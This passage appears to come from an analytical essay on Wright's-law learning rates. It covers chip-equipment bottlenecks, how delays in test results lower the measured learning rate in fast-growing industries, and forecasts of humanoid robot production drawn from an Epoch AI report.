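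One bottleneck is equipment. Advanced chips need extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which cost about $300 million each and come only from the Dutch company ASML. Each machine takes months to assemble and test, and its parts come from specialised suppliers that can't expand quickly either. Concrete also takes about a month to reach full strength, and new equipment has to run for weeks or months before slow failures show up. Capable humanoid robots would add little, because machines already do nearly everything in an advanced fab except maintenance and repairs. People can also train for the simpler technician jobs in two or three months.

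He gives ASML's output as about 65 machines a quarter in some places and about 65 a year in others. Only the yearly figure is consistent with his statement that a rise to more than 200 a year would change his mind, because 65 a quarter is already 260 a year. The yearly figure also helps his argument, since it makes the equipment shortage four times as severe as the quarterly figure implies.

The forecast is about output, and most of it has no bearing on how much a fab learns from each wafer. Capacity normally means the number of wafers fabs can process. If AI raised yield from 70% to 90%, the same machines would produce 29% more working chips, but capacity in wafers would not change. The extra growth he predicts totals only 4% to 6% over three years. Raising yield from 70% to about 74% would produce that many more working chips with no new machines.

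A shortage of machines could even raise the measured learning rate if AI engineers kept finding savings while output hardly grew. The extra wafers in his forecast would account for almost none of those savings, since 6% more output lowers cost by only about 2% at a 20% learning rate.

He does touch on learning when he explains why fabs can't simply simulate their yield. A change at step 50 can cause defects at step 350. Some failures appear only when a fab runs a thousand wafers a day, and sensors may not record the cause. He expects AI to make defect analysis far faster, but each round of wafers would still take months, so a large gain would have to come from learning more in each round.

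He says several kinds of evidence would change his mind, including a simulation that predicts yield accurately without wafers. That would be direct evidence about learning per unit, whereas a tripling of ASML's production would be evidence only about output. A reader could accept his account of the equipment shortage and still expect learning rates to rise.

### When growth outruns the results

Wright's law is based on the total number of units ever made, but a factory can learn from a unit only after someone has tested it. This delay matters in a fast-growing industry. If cumulative output doubles in the time one test takes, the industry has not yet learned from half of the units ever made.

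When cumulative output doubles at a steady pace, the share of units with known results is

2^(−delay ÷ doubling time)

Cost is what it would have been at that smaller output. The table assumes a 20% learning rate and a delay of three months, roughly the time an advanced wafer spends in processing.

| Time for output to double | Share of units with known results | Extra cost due to the delay |
|---|---|---|
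| 24 months | 92% | 3% |
| 12 months | 84% | 6% |
| 6 months | 71% | 12% |
| 3 months | 50% | 25% |
| 1 month | 13% | 95% |

When growth is steady, the extra cost is constant, so the measured learning rate stays at 20%. In an industrial explosion, doublings get shorter, so the delay adds more cost each time and the measured rate falls. If an industry speeds up from yearly to three-month doublings over six doublings of output, its measured rate is about 18%. If it then speeds up to one-month doublings over the next five, the rate is about 12%. The delay would also slow the acceleration, so a real industry would probably never get that far ahead of its results.

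Faster doubling also leaves time for fewer consecutive experiments. An industry that doubles every two years can run eight rounds of three-month tests per doubling, each building on the last, but if it doubles every three months, it can run only one round.

For robots, the delay depends on what engineers are trying to learn. They can find out within minutes whether a new way of gripping a part works by trying it on a thousand robots, but they need a year to discover that a gearbox wears out after a year of use, unless they can age it artificially. If output is doubling every three months, fifteen-sixteenths of all robots will be less than a year old when the first gearboxes fail, and all of them may have the same weak gearbox. A cautious company would wait before expanding, which is another reason to doubt that the number of robots could double every few weeks soon after AI took over their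 design.

AI could shorten the delay, which would affect learning more in a fast-growing industry than in a slow one. If short-loop measurements cut the delay from three months to one, an industry with yearly doublings would save about 4% of its costs, while one with monthly doublings would save 36%.

### Robot production with ordinary engineers

Robot output may grow very quickly even if none of this happens. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report from the research organisation Epoch AI, assumes that ordinary engineers and workers run the factories and that robots don't help build robots. It estimates that companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that production is doubling every six months. Production of four-legged robots is about 81,000 a year and doubling every ten months, while production of industrial robot arms, a much older product,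 takes about eight years to double.

They then estimate how much faster production could grow if robots suddenly became useful for most manual work, relying mainly on historical cases. When the United States entered the Second World War, the annual growth of its fighter plane output rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold. In the most comparable cases, such shocks multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. Across all the cases, the multiplier ranged from about 1.2 for small drones after Russia's invasion of Ukraine to more than 4 for American synthetic rubber, which started from almost nothing.

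The tightest limit on humanoid production is the supply of reducers, the sets of gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement a joint needs. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers, one of the main types, each year. A humanoid needs about six, so that output would cap production at about 500,000 humanoids a year even if no other industry bought any. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more elsewhere. If demand surges at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million is plausible.

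At today's growth rate, building a factory takes as long as doubling output. If a factory took nine months to build, the industry would have made nearly three times as many robots by the time it opened as when engineers settled its layout. Some of what the industry learned from making those robots would be used only in the next factory.

Production on this scale would lower costs substantially even without advanced AI. If annual output reached 5 million by the end of 2030 after several years of rapid growth, companies would have made roughly 4 million humanoids in total. Forethought puts the total made by 2025 at no more than 100,000, so production would have doubled more than five times. Over those doublings, a 20% learning rate would cut the cost by about 70%, and a 50% rate would cut it by about 97%.

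These projections also show how easily someone could mistake ordinary learning for a jump. Suppose the price of a humanoid of fixed capability falls by 90% by the end of 2030. With a starting count of 100,000 robots, that is a learning rate of 35%. But most of those were small companion robots and other simple machines. Working backwards from the 16,000 recent-generation robots added in 2025, with a doubling every six months, gives a starting count of about 21,000 at the end of that year and a learning rate of 26%. AI would have to raise the learning rate by more than that nine-point gap before price data alone could reveal the effect.
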